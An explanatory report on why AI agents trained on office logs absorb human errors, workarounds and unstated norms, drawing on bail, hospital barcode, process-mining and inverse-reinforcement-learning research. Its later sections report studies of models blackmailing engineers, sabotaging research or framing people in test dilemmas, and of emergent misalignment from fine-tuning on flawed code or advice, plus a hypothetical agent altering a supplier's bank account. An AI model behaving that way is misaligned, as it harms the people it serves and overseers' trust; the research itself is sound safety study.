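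The program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients in the United States often have less access to care, so insurers and hospitals had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. As a result, Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients among those who automatically qualified for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

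The error came from using spending to stand for medical need. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, and the spending records were accurate. Because the error ran in the same direction for a large group of people, more data would only have reproduced it more exactly.

Once somebody noticed the problem, they could fix much of it without a new kind of model. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. They needed records of the patients' actual illnesses to do this. The payments office would have a similar problem if it counted a payment as correct whenever the supplier didn't complain, because suppliers rarely complain about being paid too much.

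### Outcomes nobody saw

Sometimes no record of the result exists. If a clerk refuses to pay an invoice because it looks fraudulent, and nobody investigates, the office never finds out whether it was. *The Selective Labels Problem* names this difficulty and describes it in bail decisions, where the court can learn whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant.

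A model trained only on released defendants can easily underestimate the risk of releasing those who were jailed. Suppose judges release young men with a record only when a supportive family attends the hearing, and the data doesn't record who attended. Most of those released return to court, so the model rates young men with a record as low risk. It would then recommend releasing others whom the judges had good reason to keep in jail.

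Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way around this with data from New York City. Courts there assigned cases more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges released more of them than others. The researchers started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they therefore knew. They had the model pick the riskiest of these to jail, until as many were jailed as under a stricter judge, and compared the results with that judge's.

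The model did much better than the judges. In a broader simulation, it could reduce missed court dates, which the paper counts as crime, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These are estimates of what would have happened, and the larger figures depend on guesses about defendants the judges had jailed.

The method depends on the judges disagreeing. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there are no outcomes for that kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps by treating the experts' consistent choices as evidence of the missing outcomes. This is sensible when the experts agree because they are right. At St George's, where the selectors shared a prejudice, it would have treated their prejudiced rejections as evidence that the applicants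 would have done badly.

A more capable model can't recover these outcomes from the log, because nobody recorded them. It may guess better from what it has read about similar cases elsewhere, but the office still has to collect some outcomes to check those guesses. For example, the office could investigate a random sample of the invoices its clerks refused. Few offices do this without a particular reason, because each investigation takes time and most will probably confirm that the clerk was right.

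### How one error leads to another

The remaining fault appears when a model has to take many steps in a row. A log of human work contains only situations that people's earlier actions led to. A model that makes a mistake may end up in a situation that no clerk was ever in, and the log will have no example of what to do next.

Suppose the model is paying an invoice from Delta Printing and mistakenly opens the record of another supplier, Delta Plumbing. A clerk would notice the wrong address and go back. But if the clerks never opened the wrong record, or the log doesn't show them going back, the model has no example of how to recover. It may change Delta Plumbing's bank account to match the invoice and carry on.

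Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much a model's early mistakes can add to its total errors. Suppose a task has 10 steps, and the model has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step while it is in familiar situations. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of wrong steps per task would be 0.1. In the worst case, the first mistake makes every later step wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils 10 steps, a mistake at the second spoils 9, and so on, so the expected number of wrong steps can be as high as 1% of 10 + 9 + ... + 1, or 0.55.

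For a task with 20 steps, the same calculation gives 2.1 mistakes, almost four times as many. In general, the limit grows with the square of the number of steps. It is usually stated as an average of at most T²ε mistakes, where T is the number of steps and ε is the chance of a mistake at each one.

This is a worst case, and in most offices mistakes are easier to correct. If a manager catches the wrong record before the payment goes out and puts the invoice back in the queue, the mistake affects only a few steps. The total number of affected steps then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

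An ordinary test on the log won't reveal the problem, because each test row starts from a situation that a clerk reached. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) reports that a model can do well on such a test and still perform much worse when its own actions determine its next inputs. Researchers first noticed this in 1989 with a system that learned to drive, and it has come up repeatedly in work on self-driving cars. If a human driver always stays in the middle of the lane, the recordings contain few examples of steering back from the edge.

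Ross and Bagnell's solution was to keep training the model on the situations its own actions lead to. Their methods start with the expert in control and gradually hand over to the model. They worked better than plain imitation in a racing game and a version of *Mario Bros.* But they need an expert, or a program that plays as well as one, to show the model what to do during training, so a log alone isn't enough.

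Developers often train current AI agents by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. This gives the agents plenty of experience with their own mistakes, and compounding error is much less of an obstacle than it was in 2010. Agents now finish long software jobs in which they write faulty code, read the error message and try again.

But an agent can recover from a mistake only if something shows it the mistake. Faulty code usually produces an error message, whereas a payment to Delta Plumbing instead of Delta Printing may go through without one. The first sign of trouble may be a phone call from the printer a month later, and the office's log doesn't include phone calls. On the hardest questions in the tests by Gruenbaum and colleagues, agents also seem to have stopped at a wrong record that looked right.

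## Workarounds and norms in the training data

The clerks who misread the tax rule would probably want to correct their mistake, whereas Clerk A split the furniture bill on purpose and may do it again. A model that learns from the log treats both as things clerks often do in a certain situation. It can't learn what the office permits from how often clerks do something, because people often do things they aren't supposed to do and seldom do some things that nobody would mind.

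### Why people work around the rules

*Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) draws on more than 300 articles about workarounds in places such as hospitals, factories and call centers. Most of the workarounds involved an obstacle, a conflict of goals, or both. The obstacle might be a slow procedure or software that lacks a necessary function. In a conflict of goals, the worker wants something the organization doesn't, or two managers want different things.

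In Alter's account, someone who meets an obstacle thinks of possible workarounds, weighs their benefits against the effort and the risk of being noticed, and may also consider whether using one would be right. The result depends heavily on what the person knows. Workarounds are more likely to cause new problems when the people who devise them don't understand why the procedure exists. If Clerk A thinks the second approval is a formality, splitting the bill saves a day and seems harmless.

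Some workarounds prevent errors. Alter mentions engineers who knew from experience that their software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids unless they entered temperatures as though the pipes would run cold. Managers also sometimes expect workarounds, for example when a company's old software can't handle a new billing plan.

Other workarounds are dangerous. In five nursing homes, the ordering software blocked excessive doses of medication. Staff got past the block by entering several smaller doses of the same drug, when they should have asked the doctor or pharmacist whether the dose was too high.

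Workarounds can also make the records false. A model trained on the engineers' files would learn that hot pipes are cold. In two New England states in the 1980s, payment for treating a stroke began to depend on the diagnosis, and the share of strokes given the more severe, better-paid diagnosis rose from 28% to 72%. A model trained on those records might infer that strokes had become much more severe.

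Alter doesn't draw an exact line between legitimate and dishonest workarounds. An accountant who advises a client to split one large contract into two to get a permitted tax deduction is doing a competent job. A technician who records their own mistake as the customer's is lying. The accountant's client and Clerk A did much the same thing, and both would leave a record of two smaller amounts. The difference is that the tax regulations permit the split, while the head of payments wants the parts added up.

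### Barcodes on the doorjamb

Because Alter collected published examples, the theory can't show how common each kind of workaround is or how many a log would reveal. A study of hospital nurses gives a better idea of how many would appear in a log.

Many hospitals use barcodes to check that each patient gets the right drug and dose at the right time. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the order. The nurse can then correct the problem or override the alert and enter a reason. A nurse who can't scan a barcode can also override the system.

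In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied these systems at five American hospitals from 2003 to 2006. They watched nurses give out drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and took part in one hospital's review of what could go wrong. They also analyzed a month of override records from four of the hospitals.

Researchers found 15 types of workaround among nurses who had to scan barcodes when giving drugs. Nurses skipped steps, did them in the wrong order or added steps of their own. Some recorded a drug as given before the patient had swallowed it. Others stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorjambs, carts or their own belt rings and scanned those instead of the wristbands. This creates a risk of giving a drug to the wrong patient.

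The 31 probable causes were mostly practical. Patients chewed their wristbands, batteries died, and labels reminding nurses to scan the barcode covered the barcode on some drugs. Some computer carts were too big to fit into patients' rooms.

Nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of the medications they recorded (31,772 of 307,698). When they scanned patients, the figure was 4.2%. Koppel and colleagues point out that these aren't rates of workarounds. Some overrides are reasonable responses to an emergency or a broken scanner, and many workarounds involve no override. For example, when a nurse scans a barcode on a doorjamb instead of the patient's wristband, the system records a correct scan of the wristband.

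Koppel and colleagues cite the override logs as evidence for only 3 of the 15 types of workaround. They learned of the other 12 by watching nurses, talking to staff and attending meetings. A model trained on the logs alone would have had little chance of detecting those 12, and would have treated the doorjamb scans as examples of nurses following the procedure.

Even for overrides, the log often contained little explanation. In 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan, without saying whether the problem was the barcode, the scanner or something else.

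The researchers found no malicious workarounds, and some were meant to help the patient. A nurse might skip scanning a wristband to avoid waking the patient, or give an urgent drug without scanning it. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a later study of nurses using electronic medication records, describes workarounds as part of the tension of trying to be a "good nurse." In such cases, a nurse may break a written rule to follow a norm of the profession.

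The study didn't measure how often any of this harmed patients. It may also have missed some workarounds, because the nurses knew the researchers were watching and staff may have come to regard some workarounds as best practice. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* addressed the problem of nurses knowing they were watched by using disguised observation in four Dutch hospitals.

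### When most purchases are split

Suppose the payments office makes 200 purchases a year costing between $5,000 and $10,000, and for 70% of them the clerks have the supplier split the bill into two parts, each under the limit. The office trains an AI agent on these records to place orders and pay for them. If the agent always takes the most common action, it will ask for two bills for every purchase in this range.

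| In one year | Clerks | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases billed in two parts | 140 | 200 |
| Invoices | 340 | 400 |
| Invoices over $5,000 without a second approval | 0 | 0 |
| Purchases over $5,000 without a second approval | 140 | 200 |

A manager who checks the invoices one at a time will find no breach in either column. The agent may even seem like an improvement, because it needs no second approvals, while the clerks took up a manager's time with 60 of them.

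A model that only approves invoices would not decide whether to split a bill, but it would still approve both halves of a bill that had been split, because the clerks always did.

To find the breaches, the manager has to add up the invoices for each purchase. This is easy if every invoice has an order number. Otherwise the manager has to guess from the supplier and the dates, and will sometimes combine two orders that different departments placed independently.

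The same issue comes up when one AI model checks another's work. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking an agent's next action before it is carried out. One checker gets only the action and its details, like the manager with a single invoice. The other also gets the agent's earlier steps and the surrounding circumstances, and has to reconstruct the relevant facts before deciding whether the action would break a policy. It is told not to infer facts that the inputs don't support. This precaution is sensible, but in the chairs example it would mean the checker could flag the second invoice only if something in the records connected it to the first.

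Adding up the invoices doesn't show whether the clerks were allowed to split them. The head of payments may have told them years ago that regular suppliers could bill in parts and forgotten to update the manual, or managers may never have noticed the splitting. The log would be the same in both cases, even if the clerks split 95% of the purchases.

A rare action can also be legitimate. For example, a manual might let one clerk approve a large payment alone if a flood has closed the office and no manager can be reached. This may have happened once in ten years. A model trained on the logs would have little to distinguish that approval from a mistake, so in the next flood the agent might leave an urgent bill unpaid while it waited for a manager.

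### Comparing a log with the official process

Companies already have software for finding departures from the rules. Process mining analyzes event logs to show how work is really done, and one branch of it, conformance checking, compares the log with the process the organization prescribes.

An analyst first models the prescribed process. For the payments office, it might be "receive invoice, approve, get a second approval if the amount is over $5,000, pay." The software then compares each case's events with the model in order and marks any mismatch, such as a missing or repeated step. It would flag a $7,200 invoice that went straight from the first approval to payment. It wouldn't flag the chairs, because each case in this log is an invoice and both invoices followed the process. If the analyst redefined a case as a purchase, the software would flag the missing approval.

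Such software finds deviations but doesn't distinguish the ones that matter. Grohs, Cordes and Rehse (2025), in *A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations*, point out that many are false alarms. If a log shows someone logging out without having logged in, the log is probably wrong. A tax payment has no purchase order, so it will break a rule that every invoice needs one, even though nobody has done anything improper.

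Grohs and colleagues propose that analysts ask five questions about a deviation, in this order:

1. Is the log wrong?
2. Is the model of the process wrong or out of date?
3. Does something about the case justify an exception?
4. Does this kind of deviation help or harm the organization overall?
5. Would doing something about it be worth the cost?

The first three questions are about a single case. For the last two, the analyst looks at similar deviations together and may recommend that the organization prevent the practice, ignore it or adopt it as standard.

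In the case of the chairs, the fourth question is the difficult one. Splitting the bill saves a day's wait, but it also breaks an internal rule and removes a safeguard against fraud. Analysts typically discuss such trade-offs with the process managers, according to Grohs and colleagues, who leave a more structured way of resolving them to future research.

They considered including the worker's intentions but dropped them after interviewing practitioners, because someone who means well can still do harm. Leaving intentions out makes sense when a company is deciding whether to keep a practice, but it's less helpful when the company wants to know whether Clerk A did anything wrong.

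Eight experienced practitioners tried the framework on invented examples and found no important gaps. Their assessments were mostly similar, but the study didn't test whether they were correct. That would have been hard because the examples left a lot to interpretation.

Machine learning can automate some of the detection. *Machine learning in business process management* (2024), a review, describes a 2022 method that uses one neural network to remove noisy cases from the log and another to sort cases into classes of workaround. Somebody has to define those classes, so the method suits workarounds that people already know about. Looking for unusual cases wouldn't help much in the payments office either, because a large purchase with a single bill is the unusual case there.

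Even a perfect detector would show only that the clerks had split a bill, and researchers have taken different views on what the organization should do about it. *A Situational Perspective on Workarounds in IT-enabled business processes* (2014) contrasts compliance research, which treats workarounds as failures of control, with process-redesign research, which treats them as an important source of improvement. *Why Managers Tolerate Workarounds* (2014) examines situations in which managers could tolerate or prohibit a workaround. According to *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms*, workarounds can become official practice if the organization has suitable ways of reviewing them.

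### The dispute over decision traces

Some investors think that AI agents should deliberately learn from past exceptions. In December 2025, Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg of the venture capital firm Foundation Capital argued in the essay *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity* that agents need both rules and "decision traces," records of how people applied the rules, when they made exceptions and who approved them. A company would connect these records in a searchable "context graph." They write, in a passage quoted in *Context Graphs*, that the traces show "which precedents actually govern reality."

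A decision trace in this sense should contain more than a typical log entry. *Context Graphs* gives the example of a 20% discount. The sales system records that the customer got the discount, and the context graph would record why somebody allowed it. An agent with access to the reason could handle a similar request without asking a manager to reconsider the whole question.

The idea also resembles the case for asking experts about past incidents. People rarely think of every exception when they write a rule, and a collection of real exceptions would show an agent where the rule had caused trouble.

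The software company FlexRule replied in January 2026 that this would turn precedent into policy. In its example, a vice president gives a customer 30% off because of bad service, intending it as a one-off. A month later, an agent handling a similar customer finds the discount in the context graph and suggests another 30%. If the agent does this often enough, the discounted price becomes the normal one.

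FlexRule also argues that an agent working from precedents can't properly explain its decisions. If it refused a claim, its only explanation would be that the claim resembled 500 others the company had refused. FlexRule wants companies to state their decision rules before an agent acts, and to keep traces for audits and learning afterwards.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the question. Foundation Capital's *Context graphs, one month in* names five companies in the firm's portfolio that are building context graphs: Maximor, PlayerZero, Tessera, Tonkean and Regie. FlexRule sells software for writing explicit decision models. Jessica Talisman, who works as an information architect, argues in her talk *Context Graph and Process Knowledge* that companies must draw out their experts' tacit knowledge before traces will be much use. The talk appeared on the website of Neo4j, which sells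 graph databases.

FlexRule's example is invented, and it works best against a system that stores the discount without the reason. If the trace records the bad service, the agent can see that an ordinary customer shouldn't get 30% off. But the vice president decided about one customer and may not have meant to promise the same discount to everyone with a similar complaint. The reason makes it easier to judge which cases are similar, but it doesn't establish that the decision was a precedent. Courts can rely on precedent partly because they have rules about whose decisions bind whom, and few sales departments have such rules.

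*We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, an article from the research and advisory firm Forrester, accepts that decision traces would be valuable but says that a company also has to record who made each decision, under what authority, and whether it still holds. Otherwise, "agents learn from stale precedents." The article recommends building on enterprise architecture, the practice of mapping an organization's systems and what they are for. Forrester advises people who do this work.

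Forrester also notes that people often settle exceptions to prices or credit limits by phone and in corridors. A context graph would be most complete in areas like software development, where discussions already take place on a computer, and would have gaps in some areas where decisions matter most. Dharmesh Shah, chief technology officer of the software company HubSpot, had the more basic objection that most companies haven't yet put their ordinary data in order. Quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar “Why”*, he compared asking them for decision traces to asking someone without a car to install a three-car garage.

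A trace can also gain authority as people or agents pass it on. *EAIR* (2026) tests this with a request for an 18% discount on a contract renewal. One finance manager has a personal inclination about the request, but hasn't made a decision and doesn't speak for the department. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked it. The request then passes through six roles, and only the first agent sees the meeting transcript. The others work from what earlier ones wrote, so by the time someone drafts an email to the customer, the manager's inclination may be described as an approval. Nothing in the system records that the committee wasn't asked, so an agent can't notice that an approval is missing unless it knows that one was necessary.

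One remedy is to ask the person who makes an exception what they mean by it. *Context Graphs*, from Leena AI, a company that sells AI agents, describes a design in which the agent sends an unclear case to a manager and asks for the decision, the reason, and whether this is a one-time exception or a repeatable precedent. That would deal with FlexRule's example and would take a few seconds of the vice president's time. The manager may still answer carelessly or lack the authority to set a precedent.

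The remedy also works only for exceptions that somebody asks about. In the payments office, no one asked about the 140 split purchases, so no one approved them as exceptions. An agent searching the old records for similar cases would find all 140 and no objections to them.

### A rule that nobody breaks

Prohibitions are hard to learn from a log because it lacks examples. If all the clerks follow the norm against paying relatives' firms, the log will contain no such payments.

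A clean record can still be evidence that people follow a rule, and it's possible to calculate how strong the evidence is. Suppose a clerk who has an opportunity to break the norm does so with probability p, and that each opportunity is independent of the others. The probability of no breaches in n opportunities is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To find the highest breach rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

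> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no breaches would be less than one in 20.

| Opportunities, with no breach | Upper bound on the breach rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

(For 20 opportunities, 3/n gives 15%, which is slightly too high. The table uses the exact answer.)

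Clerks can break the norm against paying relatives only when a relative has a firm that the office might pay. An ordinary invoice from Delta Printing gives them no such opportunity, so the clean record in the last row is weaker evidence than the office's 10,000 invoices a year suggest. If the opportunity arose 20 times, clerks who were willing to break the norm about one time in seven would still have about a 5% chance of a clean record.

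The log doesn't list the clerks' relatives, so nobody can use it to count how many opportunities the clerks had to pay a relative's company, or to be sure that none of them did. A payment to a brother-in-law's cleaning company would look like any other cleaning bill. The calculation is useful only if a breach would be recognizable in the records.

Even if clerks had 10,000 real opportunities to do something and never did it, that wouldn't show that the office forbids it. The clerks have never paid an invoice at 3 a.m., but only because they don't work at night. An AI agent that works all night needs to know that it may pay an invoice at 3 a.m. but must not pay a brother-in-law's firm at any hour, and the log contains no examples of either.

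A language model trained on general text about conflicts of interest may hold back a payment to a cleaning company owned by a clerk's brother-in-law, but only if it has information about the relationship. It also can't determine from general text whether this office permits such payments when the clerk declares the relationship and someone else approves the bill.

### Aggressive dogs

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* that labels made by applying a rule's conditions to recorded facts are harsher than people's own judgments of whether someone has broken the rule. A company would be making labels this way if it tried to solve these problems by listing the clerks' relatives, linking invoices that belong to the same purchase, and having a program mark as a violation anything that meets the rule's conditions.

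Researchers collected labels for four sets of images or text, each paired with a rule. One rule was an apartment building's ban on aggressive dogs. Some participants, who didn't know about the ban, answered factual questions about each photograph, such as whether the dog looked aggressive. The researchers inferred from their answers whether the dog would violate the ban. Other participants read the ban and judged directly whether the dog violated it.

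The factual answers resulted in more items being labeled as violations. The average difference between the two kinds of label ranged from 8% for a dress code to 20% for the dogs. Models trained on the factual labels were more likely than those trained on the other kind to report a violation where people who knew the rule saw none.

People who know they are judging a violation may think about the rule's purpose or give the owner the benefit of the doubt, which someone who is only describing a dog has no reason to do. The participants weren't judging rules from their own workplaces, so the gap could be larger or smaller among people who work together under the rule they are judging.

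The same thing could easily happen with the furniture invoices. A person asked only for facts would confirm that they came from one supplier on one day and added up to more than $5,000. The head of payments, asked whether anyone had broken the rule, might remember that two departments were moving offices that week and had each ordered their own chairs. If the office used the flags from conformance checking to train a model to spot violations, the model would learn to flag people the head of payments would excuse.

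The solution in this case is to ask people the question that the model will have to answer. Labeling then takes extra time from someone who knows the rule, instead of happening as a by-product of the work.

### Norms that leave a record

Some norms appear in ordinary records because following or enforcing them requires an action. If Clerk A passes every bill from a certain cleaning company to a colleague, the log will contain a series of reassignments. An analyst who noticed them could ask why, and might learn about both the brother-in-law and the norm. There may also be a rejected application on record if a clerk refuses to add a relative's firm to the list of suppliers, but there will be no record if the clerk never suggests the firm.

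Corrections are useful too. Over one year, the barcode systems at four of the hospitals Koppel and colleagues studied recorded 23,828 alerts after which the nurse apparently changed the drug or the patient instead of overriding the warning. Each record contains both the nurse's first attempt and evidence that the nurse then accepted it was wrong. A log that keeps only the final, correct action would lose both, so a company that plans to train a model on its records should keep the attempts that people abandoned or reversed.

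A reprimand is often the clearest evidence of what an office permits. If the head of payments once wrote to a clerk, "Please don't let Northside bill us in parts again," that message is better evidence than the 140 split purchases. But the event log wouldn't include it, and a model trained on both the log and the messages might learn little from it, since it is one message among thousands. The developers would have to find it and either put it in the agent's instructions or mark the split purchases as examples to avoid.

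Reprimands are also an incomplete record of norms. A manager can object only to what they notice, and may be stricter with a new clerk than with an old friend. A single complaint may reflect one person's taste. The evidence for a norm is stronger if several people object to the same thing, and if the person who did it apologizes or tries to hide it.

Staff can also disapprove of someone for following the written rule, as when clerks grumble about a new colleague who insists on a second approval before buying the chairs. A model trained on those complaints would learn a real norm of the office, and also learn to ignore the finance manual.

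## Why behavior does not reveal its reasons

A clerk's reason for splitting a bill partly determines whether it is harmless, and a log usually fits several explanations. Suppose Manager B is on leave for all of March, so second approvals take a week, and three clerks split the same kinds of purchases. One wants suppliers paid quickly. Another would rather follow the manual but can't get urgent orders out without an approver. The third is buying things that the head of payments would refuse.

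Their rows for March look alike. The clerks would behave differently only if something in the office changed.

| Situation | Wants speed | Has no approver | Is hiding purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, when approvals take a week | Splits | Splits | Splits |
| Manager B returns and approvals take a day | Splits | Stops | Splits |
| Approvals take a minute | Stops | Stops | Splits |

A model trained on the March data would probably keep splitting in every row, because those data contain no examples of anything else. To do better, it would need information about what the clerk wanted.

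### From actions to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring people's goals from their behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and a program learns to earn the highest total score. The inverse method starts with a record of behavior and searches for the reward function that would explain it. Goals are more useful than a list of past actions when circumstances change. An agent given the first clerk's only goal, speed, could stop splitting once approvals took a minute.

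People don't always choose the best action, so the method has to allow for mistakes. A common assumption is that people usually choose well and sometimes slip, with bad choices less likely the worse they are:

> probability of an action ∝ e^(value of the action)

In the office where clerks split 140 of 200 purchases, the odds of splitting were 140 to 60. Under this method, clerks would appear to value splitting more than a single bill by about 0.85 on the method's scale, which is the natural logarithm of 140/60.

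The method would treat the misread tax code in the same way. If code B is correct and the clerks enter code A 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, and the method would assign code A a value about 1.39 higher than code B's. But the clerks want to enter the correct code and have misunderstood the rule. The assumption allows for random errors, but it leads the method to treat systematic errors as preferences.

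### Many goals for one behavior

A natural solution is to infer people's mistakes along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behavior alone can't separate the two. They describe a person with a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, for how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. Together these produce the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation:

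> p(R) = π

A program that knows π has to find both p and R. This is like having to find two numbers when all you know is that their product is 12. Each of these descriptions of a clerk gives exactly the same behavior:

| What the clerk wants | How the clerk decides |
|---|---|
| Prompt payment and little fraud | Sensibly, but underestimates the risk of fraud |
| Nothing | Follows fixed habits, whatever the goal |
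| To do exactly what the clerk does | Always picks the most rewarding action |
| To avoid everything the clerk does | Always picks the least rewarding action |
| Late payment and plenty of fraud | Does what the first clerk would do with the opposite goals |

The proof is that for any goal, one can define a planner that ignores the goal and outputs the observed behavior. If a program makes no assumptions about how people decide, whatever it does, some goal that fits the behavior makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

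Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of goal and planner that explains the clerk's behavior must contain enough information to reproduce it, so the pair's description can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behavior itself. The description of a clerk who wants nothing and follows fixed habits is about that short. A realistic description is probably longer because it also has to specify how strong each bias is. Occam's razor therefore favors the absurd answers. It also can't distinguish a person's real goals from their opposites, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs to the description.

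The last claim and the claim about absurd answers follow from the mathematics, given a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic description is longer, and support this by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational.

People still manage to guess each other's goals, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong in pursuing it, and that a program needs some of these assumptions too. A language model has probably picked up many of them from text. Given a clerk who splits bills, it would rate "wants to save time" as far more likely than "wants fraud and reasons backwards". The absurd rows of the table therefore matter less in practice, but this doesn't help much with the three clerks in March, because all of their motives are ordinary.

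Observing varied situations helps more with those clerks. If people always chose the best action, watching them in enough different situations would reveal their goals. An analyst could check whether clerks kept splitting in weeks when Manager B was back or a deputy could approve. But a clerk who did might want speed or might just be used to splitting. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies with unlimited observation, since it starts from a program that already specifies what the person would do in every situation.

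Another option is to ask the clerk. The answer provides evidence that more rows in the log can't, but using it requires assuming that the clerk is honest and knows the reason. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that people's own assessments could resolve the question, since people have blind spots about their biases and give different answers about their values when the order of the questions changes.

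### Asthma and pneumonia

Sometimes a record suggests the opposite of what the experts were thinking. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

A neural network made the best predictions. On one dataset, 86% of the time it assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted factors, did so 77% of the time.

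Another program in the project learned readable rules from the data, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true of the patients in the records. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds that asthmatics also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent asthmatics home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

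The network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression. That model also made the mistake, but the error was in a single visible weight that anyone could change.

Caruana and colleagues later tried a newer kind of readable model, which graphs how each factor affects risk and adds up the effects, on 14,199 patients from the project. It was slightly more accurate than the other methods they tried, and it found the asthma pattern again. It also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower-risk, perhaps because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that nobody had noticed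 the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had no rule about it.

The readable rules in this case came from data, so the case doesn't show that rules elicited from doctors would have predicted better. The rules were useful because people who already knew asthma was dangerous could read them and object. The same readers could have missed a misleading pattern that looked plausible.

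The original model's predictions were also right for some purposes. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers, who would want to know how patients do with the care they actually get. The model becomes dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

Suppose the clerks in a payments office phone every supplier whose bank account has changed, and so catch nearly all the fraud on those invoices before paying. A model that learns from which payments turned out to be fraudulent will rate a changed account as safe, because few of those payments were fraudulent. If the office then uses the model to decide which calls to skip, it will skip the ones that were preventing fraud, even though any clerk could have explained the reason for them.

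### Training with and without reasons

If the reasons are missing from the records, an organization could add them to the training data. The best evidence that this helps comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

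The researchers began with about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and turned it down. They made new versions of these transcripts by giving the AI extra instructions, for example to think about rules, honesty and the limits of its knowledge. They removed the instructions before training, so the new model learned only from the responses, which now included more discussion of ethics.

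Another dataset contained no temptations for the AI. A person asked for advice about a dilemma, and Claude drafted an answer. Claude then rewrote the answer while consulting a relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

| Additional training data | Misbehavior in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI turns down similar temptations | 15% |
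| The AI also discusses its values | About 3% |
| Advice to people, without the final rewriting | 19% |
| Advice to people, rewritten to fit the constitution | About 1% |

Training on the good actions alone made only a small difference, even though the training dilemmas closely resembled the test. The advice resembled the test much less, but training on 3 million tokens of it (a token is a word or part of a word) worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas with reasoning. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behavior. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

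The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of adding reasons, because the first transcripts also contained some analysis, though less of it was about ethics, and the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the explanation. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. Their tests also measured general ethics. A language model has learned a lot about that before this training starts, but nothing about why one office adds up the bills from Northside Furniture.

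Still, a company faces a similar choice when it prepares training data. The payments office could train an agent only on purchases that got a second approval, or it could also include the head of payments' explanation for each one. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the explanations would help most with purchases unlike any in the examples, such as an order that three departments share. The office would have to test this on its own cases.

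### When bad examples spread

Examples without reasons can also teach a model much more than the people who chose them intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained well-behaved models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning. Afterwards, the models sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

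Training on flawed advice can have a similar effect to training on flawed code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and got similar results in all of them. After training on bad car advice, one model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to catch it.

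The most likely explanation is that training on the answers makes the model act more like the kind of character who would give them. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they labeled a "toxic persona", and adjusting this pattern increased or decreased the misbehavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) linked similar patterns in four other models to web documents about villains and domination.

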